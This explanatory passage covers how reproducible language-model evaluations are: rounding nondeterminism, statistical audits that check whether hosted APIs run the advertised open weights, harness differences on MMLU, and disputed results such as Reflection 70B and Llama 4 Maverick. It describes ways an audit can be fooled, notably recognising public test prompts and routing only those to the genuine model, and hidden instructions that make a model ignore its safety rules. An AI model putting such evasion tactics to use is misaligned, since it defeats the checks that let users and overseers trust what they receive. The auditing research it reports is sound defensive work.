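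A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, so a different order of addition gives slightly different probabilities. This usually doesn't affect the text unless two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that assigned 49.75 per cent to "know" and 43.91 per cent to "have". Another run of the same model on the same question assigned them 46.64 and 46.65 per cent respectively, so greedy decoding chose a different word. Everything after that word could then differ. Reasoning models have many more near-ties because they write out long working before they answer.

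Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Thinking Machines Lab attributes it to batch size, which seems the better of two explanations. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for larger and smaller batches, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes to the many parallel threads in a graphics chip, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation but rejects it as the main cause, because a program that repeats the same multiplication on a chip 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. The results of Yuan and colleagues are also compatible with the batch-size explanation, since they varied the batch size and the number and type of chips.

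They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type (two Nvidia chips), chip count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They also tried three number formats. BF16, which is very common in practice, is the least precise, and FP32 is the most precise. The table gives the standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points.

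| Format | Bits for the digits | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0.12 |

The 9-point spread on AIME amounts to about three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger test the spread was about one point. The wording of the answers was far less stable than the score. With BF16, more than 90 per cent of the model's answers on the larger test diverged at some point between arrangements, compared with 2.2 per cent with FP32.

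A gap of a few points between a developer's score and an outsider's on a short test may therefore be due only to rounding. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a test many times with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars. On AIME, raising the number of runs from 16 to 64 cut the same model's spread in BF16 from 1.7 points to 0.4. A tester limited to one greedy run should use FP32.

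FP32 doubles the memory and time that a model needs, so the team also wrote a program called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged. The team did not test models above 70 billion parameters, where the effects may differ.

### What deterministic inference fixes

Deterministic inference means running a trained model so that the same request always gets the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. In its trial, 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies with ordinary software and 1,000 identical replies with the new routines.

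Other developers soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for running models. In 50 trials that mixed requests of different lengths, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The deterministic mode is slower, so a busy commercial service has a reason to leave it off.

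This removes the effect of other people's traffic, but not the effect of different chips or software versions. Thinking Machines Lab warns that even its repeatable calculations may give different results on another graphics chip. Two laboratories that want identical text have to match their chips and software as well as their weights.

The testers also have to use the same chat template, the pattern of special markers that separates the user's words from the model's. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a blog post from the vLLM project, which makes another program for running models, describes an attempt to reproduce the tool calls of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A tool call is a model's request to use another program, such as a search engine. The post advises users to download Kimi K2 with a chat template dated after a particular correction, because older templates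 cause problems. A checksum of the weights alone would not reveal this difference.

A deterministic result is repeatable but not necessarily typical. If greedy decoding produces a wrong answer that the model would give only one time in five when sampled, a deterministic system will repeat that answer every time. Two laboratories that get identical answers can also still score them differently.

The rounding objection weakens the first premise less than it may seem to. Weights determine a model's probabilities apart from small errors, which testers can reduce with higher-precision number formats and more runs. If two laboratories had different models, more runs would only measure the difference more precisely. Closed services also round their numbers, and Michaelov and colleagues note that their providers rarely if ever disclose the chips, software or precision used to produce an answer.

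### When another company runs the open model

A person who uses an open-weight model through a hosted service loses much of this certainty. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, for example, Hung (2026) tested what four models knew about AI policy around the world. Hung chose open-weight models so that others could replicate the work, but all 35,880 replies came from hosted services.

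The services changed during the study. Some early questions for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went to one company's compressed version before Hung switched to another supplier. Some questions for Alibaba's Qwen3 went to a second endpoint (a separate address at which a service offers a model) that was named after a later update. Hung treats both endpoints as having had the same weights, although an update normally means new ones. Hung simply requested the "latest" version of Mistral Large. The study records all of this, but anyone who requests the "latest" version next year will get whatever Mistral is offering by then.

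Hosted services resolve the versioning problem for open-weight models only if they run the models they advertise. Michaelov and colleagues, who suggest these services as a cheap way to use such models, are too generous in writing that they resolve the problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a provider might not run the advertised model. It could run a smaller model from the same family, an altered version, or a quantized one, whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. It could also do this for only some requests. The motive need not be dishonest, since a provider might redirect requests because one model is overloaded.

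Simple checks catch little of this. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the replies gave at best the model family, not the size or precision, and a hidden instruction could often make a model claim another identity. They also trained programs to recognise models by their writing style. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, but Cai and colleagues' programs did no better than chance at telling a model from its own 8-bit version. Token probabilities are stronger evidence, but in March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral did not return them.

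With the published weights, an outsider can do better. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and compares its replies with the service's. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the service is honest:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every reply y

Here P is the probability that the reference gives reply y to prompt x, and Q is the probability that the service does. The test works with randomly sampled replies because they need not match word for word. The auditor rejects the hypothesis if the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. The significance level is the risk of accusing an honest service, and the test's power is the chance of detecting a service that differs.

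### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt calls for a one-word answer, that the reference says "yes" 70 per cent of the time, and that the service says "yes" 50 per cent of the time. An auditor with the weights doesn't need to sample the reference at all. One pass through the model gives the probability of "yes" directly, apart from rounding, so only the service's rate is uncertain. For a significance level of 5 per cent and power of 80 per cent, the number of replies needed from the service is:

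n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 44

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the chosen significance level and power. The square roots measure how much each answer varies by chance, and the divisor is the gap to be detected.

If the auditor has to estimate both rates from samples, each side adds its own uncertainty:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

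That means about 91 replies from each side, or 182 in all, compared with 44 when the auditor has the weights. The weights reduce the sampling by about three-quarters and also let the auditor determine which of the two rates is correct.

Smaller differences are much harder to find. If the service returned "yes" 65 per cent of the time, the auditor would need about 675 replies, even knowing that the right model's rate is exactly 70 per cent. If the service instead ran the right model for nine requests in ten and sent the tenth to a substitute that returned "yes" half the time, the overall rate would be 68 per cent, and the auditor would need more than 4,000 replies.

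An honest service running the right model can also fail the test because its settings differ. For example, at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, "yes" would come up about 84 per cent of the time if "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers.

### The 2024 audit of Llama services

Most replies are longer than one word, so auditors need a way to compare whole texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested several and preferred a simple one. They collect about ten replies to each prompt from the service and ten from the reference. For any two replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token or character. They then compute:

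(average similarity within the service's replies) + (average similarity within the reference's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, a reply resembles those in the other set about as much as those in its own, and the result is close to zero. A large result is evidence that the service's model differs from the reference. To set a threshold, the team repeats the calculation on pairs of samples drawn from the reference alone.

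In trials with known alterations, such as quantization and hidden watermarks, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent with 25 prompts. It could also detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all offering one of four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as faithful. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, even though that is a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar per set of prompts.

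These past results do not show what the same companies offer today. Even at the time, a failure did not reveal its cause, which could have been compression, a watermark or a programming mistake. It also did not prove that the service was worse, because the distance between two sets of replies was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on a programming test.

A pass was not conclusive either. Together.ai said publicly that it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. Either the endpoints were not heavily quantized, or the test was not sensitive enough to detect it. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, is a co-founder of Together.ai. He disclosed this, and the team did not share its results with the company before publication.

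### Comparing ranks

The 2024 test sends the same prompt many times, so a dishonest provider could notice it and answer those requests with the genuine model while serving everyone else a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once and drawing the prompts from real conversations, so that the audit looks like ordinary use.

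For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 replies from the reference and scores each one by how far down the reference's list of likely tokens its tokens were, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The auditor then scores the service's single reply the same way and finds where it ranks among the 100. If the service is running the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall at any rank, so its ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A standard statistical test can detect bunching.

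The team measured average power as the share of substituted replies rose from zero to 100 per cent. For a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2, the average was 0.39, against 0.21 for the method of Gao and colleagues. Hidden instructions for a model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90. But for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the average was about 0.05, no better than the rate of false alarms.

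The rank test was also less sensitive to a trivial difference. When the team audited Hugging Face's hosted version of a Mistral model, the 2024 method rejected it every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every character by one position, which ruined the 2024 method's position-by-position comparison. Once the researchers restored the space, the two methods agreed.

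### Allowing for honest differences

Hosted services differ in many settings that providers seldom document, and such a setting can make an honest service look dishonest, as in the temperature example above. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) address this by widening the null hypothesis to test whether any legitimate way of running the advertised model could have produced the replies. Legitimate variations include different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and compressed weights.

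Their method relies on a difference between changing the settings and changing the model. New settings shift all the replies in a similar way, but an occasional substitute adds a few replies that stand out. An audit has three steps:

1. Score each reply by how improbable its tokens are under the advertised model, compared with what that model would typically produce. The score, z, is in standard deviations, so a normal reply is near zero.
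2. Find the one temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance around zero. This absorbs most of the effect of unknown settings.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and compare the count with a limit. The researchers set the limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, fewer than one honest reply in 700 would score above 3. Scores in real settings follow the curve less closely, and the limits were between five and eight replies in a batch of 200.

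The team tried the method on 26 ordinary endpoints for the recent open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent at every endpoint. To measure power, the researchers mixed replies from other models into those of the genuine one. When a substitute supplied one reply in ten, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. The older tests had no power when the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same settings. That comparison used adapted versions of those tests and replies of at most 30 tokens, so it may understate their power in other conditions.

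The most tempting substitution for a provider is to replace a new model with the previous release of the same size, which writes in a very similar way and is among the hardest substitutes to detect. When Mei and colleagues took the older Qwen from its developer's own platform and used long replies, the method detected the substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the older model supplied a quarter of the replies. In contrast, an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79 to 99 per cent of audits, depending on the type of request.

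Deciding what counts as legitimate is partly a matter of judgement. Without repetition penalties on the list, the method would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27 per cent of audits of short replies. Compression is more contentious. Gao and colleagues treat a 4-bit model as a departure from the published one, but Mei and colleagues include 4-bit weights on their list, and endpoints that use them nearly always pass on short replies. A customer who only wants to know whether the provider has swapped in another model might prefer Mei and colleagues' test, while a researcher trying to reproduce a published score might prefer Gao and colleagues'.

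### Moonshot's check on Kimi services

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosted services, because users blame the model when a service runs it badly. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of these came from wrong decoding settings. The company then found large differences between its own service and other providers', and concluded that quality becomes harder to control as more companies run an open model.

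It responded with a public set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The first step checks that a service enforces the right settings. Others cover reading text in images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose faults that short tests miss, such as damage from quantization. A complete run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, far more than the statistical audits need. But it measures whether a service does the work properly, which may matter more to a customer than small differences in wording.

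An earlier version, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, concentrated on tool calls. In its results from November 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls on the test prompts and Fireworks' service made 1,703, which is 13 per cent fewer. All of Fireworks' calls were in the correct format, so a tester who checked only the format would have missed the difference.

The tool-call test compares each provider with Moonshot's hosted service, not directly with the weights. A customer who uses it trusts Moonshot to run its own model correctly, though anyone with enough hardware can check that against the published weights. The prompts are also public, and Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The test is therefore better at finding mistakes than at catching fraud.

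Outsiders cannot run any of these comparisons on a closed model because they do not have the reference. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current replies with its earlier ones instead. An auditor can then detect that something has changed, but not whether the earlier or later model matches what the company advertised.

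## Comparing a model's performance with baseline models

Two laboratories comparing the same models can disagree about which is better because they may test them in different ways. The second premise of the case for open weights is that anyone can rerun a comparison under the same conditions. Publishing the weights lets anyone rerun the models but does not disclose the test conditions, which have sometimes determined the result.

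### What has to stay the same

A claim that one model beats another is shorthand. In full, it means that on a particular set of questions, asked in a particular way and marked by a particular rule, the first model got more right than the second. The second model is the baseline. If the two worked under different conditions, the gap between their scores may have little to do with the models themselves. Six conditions matter most:

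- Questions: both models must answer the same ones, from the same edition of the test.
- Prompts: the wording should match, and so should any worked examples. A "five-shot" prompt, for instance, shows the model five solved questions before the real one.
- Attempts: a model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in ten tries about 89 per cent of the time.
- Tools: a model with web search can look up what another has to recall.
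- Computing budget: reasoning models tend to score higher when the tester lets them work for longer.
- Scoring: the same reply must earn the same mark, whichever model wrote it.

Giving every model the same prompt isn't always possible or fair. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) tried to use the same prompts for many models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Anthropic's service rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that did not follow the company's own format. Claude 3 answered in whole sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with a single letter, as the test required. Without it, Claude 3 would have lost marks for the format of its answers rather than their content. Readers therefore need to know whether a comparison used the same prompt for every model or adapted the prompt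 to each.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04 per cent on MMLU. A company blog post compared this with GPT-4's score of 86.4 per cent. Mai and Liang point out that the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 had answered ordinary five-shot prompts, while Gemini Ultra had used "chain-of-thought with uncertainty routing", in which the model writes out its reasoning many times and the software takes the majority answer if enough attempts agree.

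With ordinary five-shot prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent, nearly three points below GPT-4. The method behind its headline score therefore added more than six points, while its apparent lead over GPT-4 was less than four. Either method would have allowed a fair comparison if Google had used it for both models. But a reader who saw only the two headline scores would have credited Gemini with an advantage that came partly from the method.

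### One model, one test, three scores

The software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers, called an evaluation harness, can matter even more. In 2023 users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. The company that ran the leaderboard investigated, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that all claimed to run the same test. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

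| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM (Stanford) | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The questions were the same and the prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the options. The bigger difference was in how each program decided what the model had answered:

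1. The original code looked at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, ignoring every other token.
2. HELM took the model's likeliest next token of any kind and checked whether it was the right letter.
3. The EleutherAI harness added up the log-probabilities of each complete answer, letter and text together, and took the highest total.

Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives B a higher probability than the other three letters but gives the word "Zygote" a higher probability still. The original code counts this as correct, but HELM doesn't. The third method compares the probabilities of the options' wording, so a model can rank the right letter first and still be marked wrong because it gives the wording of another option a higher probability.

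The choice of program also changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by about seven points on two of the programs and lost by four on the third. The harness that lowered the strongest models' scores raised those of the weakest, so no simple correction would have made the three sets of scores agree. EleutherAI's volunteers later changed their harness to match the original.

Anyone who downloaded LLaMA's weights could have obtained 49 or 64 per cent in good faith, so access to the weights did not prevent this confusion. It did help to explain it, because two of the three methods need the probabilities of particular tokens, which many hosted services don't return. Mai and Liang gave up the original method for that reason and instead scored the text that each model wrote.

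Even smaller changes can have similar effects. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues altered details of multiple-choice tests, such as the order of the options, and found that models' rankings were highly sensitive to these changes. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid reply. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised the company's overall score for Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 but raised the larger Maverick's only from 49 to 50, narrowing the gap between them from 13 points to 7.

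### How often reruns agree

Mai and Liang's rerun of MMLU covered 25 models whose developers had published a score. For the 17 with open weights, the new score differed from the developer's by about one point on average, and it was higher more often than lower. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by about three points on average. Claude 2.1 had the largest drop, from 78.5 to 73.5 per cent.

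The results support the conclusion that it was harder to find out why the scores differed when a model was closed. They do not establish that closed developers exaggerate more, because the reported figures for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from internal snapshots that outsiders could not use, and the Claude models needed altered prompts. Most developers, open and closed, had not said that they used a public harness, and many gave too little detail for anyone to rebuild their prompts.

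Later results look better for hosted services. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with its own result. For each model it calculated:

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) ÷ standard error of Epoch AI's score

A z value beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the 5 per cent level. GPT-5's reported score was 85.7 per cent and its measured score was 84.5, with a standard error of 2.2, which gives a z of 0.55. The largest values were 1 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1 for Mistral Large, whose reported score came from an outside tester that the company endorsed. None of the eight models' reported scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's results, and the four closed models agreed with those results about as well as the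 four open ones.

This check covered only one test. Its standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated its score by about four points, and in some cases six, without being caught. Within that margin, hosted access was enough to confirm the developers' claims.

### Whether a gap is larger than chance

A test is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores. Suppose that a baseline model gets 80 per cent of 500 questions right and a new model gets 83 per cent. If a reader knows only these two scores, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is:

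1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.048

The new model leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. The true difference could be anything from a 7.8-point lead to a 1.8-point deficit, so the scores alone don't show that the new model is better.

That calculation treats the two scores as if each model had sat a separate examination. In fact both answered the same questions, and most of those questions say nothing about which model is better, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. A paired test uses only the questions on which they differ. Suppose the new model got 25 questions right that the baseline missed, and missed 10 that the baseline got right. The net gain is still 15 questions, or 3 points, but now:

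z = (25 − 10) ÷ √(25 + 10) ≈ 2.5

If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 90 comparisons. The margin of error on the 3-point lead shrinks from 4.8 points to about 2.3, so the lead is now statistically significant.

Pairing helps because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the new model would win about 83 questions and lose 68. The net gain would again be 15, but z would be only 1.2, the same as in the unpaired calculation.

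The paired test requires a list of which questions each model got right. Developers rarely publish one, so readers of their announcements can usually do only the weaker calculation. Anyone who reruns both models gets the list, whether they use downloaded weights or a hosted service. Mai and Liang published every prompt and reply from their runs, so others can do the paired calculation without rerunning the models.

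Few researchers make even the simpler calculation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also cite a 2026 analysis which found that the leading models had similar scores on 29 of 60 widely used tests. On such tests, the top model's lead may well be smaller than the margin of error.

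Both calculations cover only the choice of questions. More questions would have made the comparison between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 more precise, but the prompts would still have been unequal.

### Reflection 70B: weights that did not match the claim

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small New York company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the world's best open-source model. He said it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. He also published the weights, and his claim was discredited after about a day.

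VentureBeat (2024) reported that Artificial Analysis ran the weights on MMLU and got the same score as for the older Llama 3 70B, well below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the files, and that the version on his company's servers was better. He then gave Artificial Analysis private access to a hosted version, which did better, though not as well as he had claimed. The testers added that "we were not able to independently verify exactly what we were testing". The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reported that new weights had appeared by 10 September, and that these also did worse than the hosted version.

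Some users suspected that the hosted version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data and ran the service, denied it. About a month after the launch he released weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code, along with a new set of scores. VentureBeat (2024) published them beside the originals:

| Test | Subject | Score claimed in September (%) | Chaudhary's rerun in October (%) |
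|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.1 | 87.6 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in his evaluation code for the inflated mathematics scores. Shumer acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

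Publishing the weights allowed people with no connection to the company to contradict its claim within a day, as advocates of open weights say it should. A user who compared the files found that the model seemed to descend from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1 as Shumer had said. Outsiders could not get a similar answer about the hosted version because they could not tell what model it was running. The October release did not settle the matter. One sceptic noted that a month was long enough to train a new model that would fit the story, and nothing in the new files could prove that they had existed in September.

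### o3 on FrontierMath: a retest without weights

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. No earlier model had scored above about 2 per cent. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's funding of the test became public only on the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions, and could see the solutions to all but 50.

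OpenAI released o3 the following April as a closed model. Epoch AI, which had created FrontierMath, tested the released model on it through OpenAI's service. Epoch AI published the results on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10 per cent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

Several conditions differed between the two results. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI said OpenAI might have used an earlier edition of the test with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was "a different model", tuned for use in products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had adjusted o3 for speed and everyday use.

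The retest showed roughly how well the released o3 did on FrontierMath, which was what most customers wanted to know, without access to the model's weights. It did not show that the December score was false, and the released model's weights would not have shown that either. To test that score, an outsider would have needed the December version, the same problems and a comparable computing budget.

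FrontierMath also exposes a weakness in the second premise, that anyone can rerun a comparison. Doing so requires the questions, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 in the current edition. Keeping the rest secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it leaves everyone else dependent on Epoch AI, even for a model whose weights are public.

### Llama 4 Maverick: the wrong model on the leaderboard

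Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, compares models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used for ranking players in games. If two models have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a voter prefers the first is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(b − a) ÷ 400</sup>)

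A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52 per cent.

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. Testers soon found that the version they had downloaded did not perform as well. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

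LMArena then tested the version that Meta had actually released. It ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported, although many models ranked between the two versions had close scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the mixed results elsewhere on early problems at the services running the model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said when he left the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder.

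The released weights let LMArena, or anyone else, measure how the public Maverick performed, but not how the experimental version did. A closed model would have allowed the same correction as long as its public version was available through a hosted service, as o3's was. The correction depended on someone independent testing the available version and checking whether it was the one in the announcement.

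### Choosing the best of many entries

The Maverick affair was part of a wider practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found 27 unnamed models from Meta on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from any academic laboratory. Developers could test several versions privately and publish only the one they liked best.

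Publishing only the highest score among several versions of a model raises the published score even if the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some are too high by chance, and the highest tends to be one of these. Its expected value is therefore greater than the expected score of any one version chosen in advance.

Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

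LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that picks the better score benefits from this kind of noise. LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary. LMArena estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

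A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on how much luck can raise a score. The margins of error on the Aya-Vision-8B scores were around 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of ten identical copies would on average score about 1.5 standard errors too high, or 17 points. That is enough to pass several rivals where scores are close together, but far less than 100 points.

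Collecting new votes does not remove the other advantage of testing many versions, which comes from real differences between them. A developer with 27 entries can learn which style voters like, then release the version with the most of that style, or only display it on the leaderboard. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model. But it is a benefit only if the models Arena voters prefer are better models, and the experimental Maverick is a reason to doubt that. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a reply is to a typical user rather than how well a model sustains long and consequential work.

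LMArena also replied that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models privately, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. Willison found the first version of this reply disappointing because it did not address the problem of choosing the best of dozens of privately tested models.

Singh and colleagues' second complaint was about who receives Arena's data. Every vote gives the developer of a hosted model another real request to learn from. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent and 41 fully open ones shared 8.9 per cent. LMArena objected that open models had received 40.9 per cent, but that is only 2.3 percentage points more than the 38.6 per cent that the paper's two groups of open models add up to.

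To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from 0 to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. But ArenaHard's rankings closely match the Arena's, so the result is good evidence that training on this data would help on the Arena, though not of how much it would help.

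The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the project after deciding that LMArena was showing Cohere's model too rarely. They asked LMArena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to cap the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time. LMArena promised only to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

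Open weights would solve little of this, because they let anyone rerun a model on the Arena's prompts but not privately repeat the two million votes.

### An open and closed comparison from late 2026

Researchers now often compare models as agents, which use tools over many steps to finish a task. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tested four closed and four open-weight models on 25 biomedical research tasks. Each task came from a paper first published between July and September 2026, after every knowledge cutoff the developers had reported, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The model received a research question and the name of a public data source, and had to download the data, analyse it and report a finding. The finding passed if it fell within the paper's margin of error or, for some tasks, matched the direction and significance of the paper's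 result.

All eight models had the same tools and the same limits of 300 steps and 90 minutes, and each tried every task three times. Each model also answered every question without data or tools, to show how well it could do by guessing.

| Model | Weights | Passed without data (%) | Passed with data (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 50.7 | 94.7 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 40.0 | 94.7 | 117 |
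| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 46.7 | 93.3 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 24.0 | 74.7 | 64 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 26.7 | 81.3 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 25.3 | 76.0 | 81 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | 26.7 | 66.7 | 43 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 24.0 | 56.0 | 97 |

The best open model trailed the best closed ones by about 13 points. Li and colleagues report a spread of 6.1 points for GLM 5.3 and 2.3 for GPT-6 Astra, based on how much each model's score varied over three attempts at the same 25 tasks. These spreads leave out the uncertainty from having only 25 tasks, each worth four points, so they aren't enough to show that the gap is reliable.

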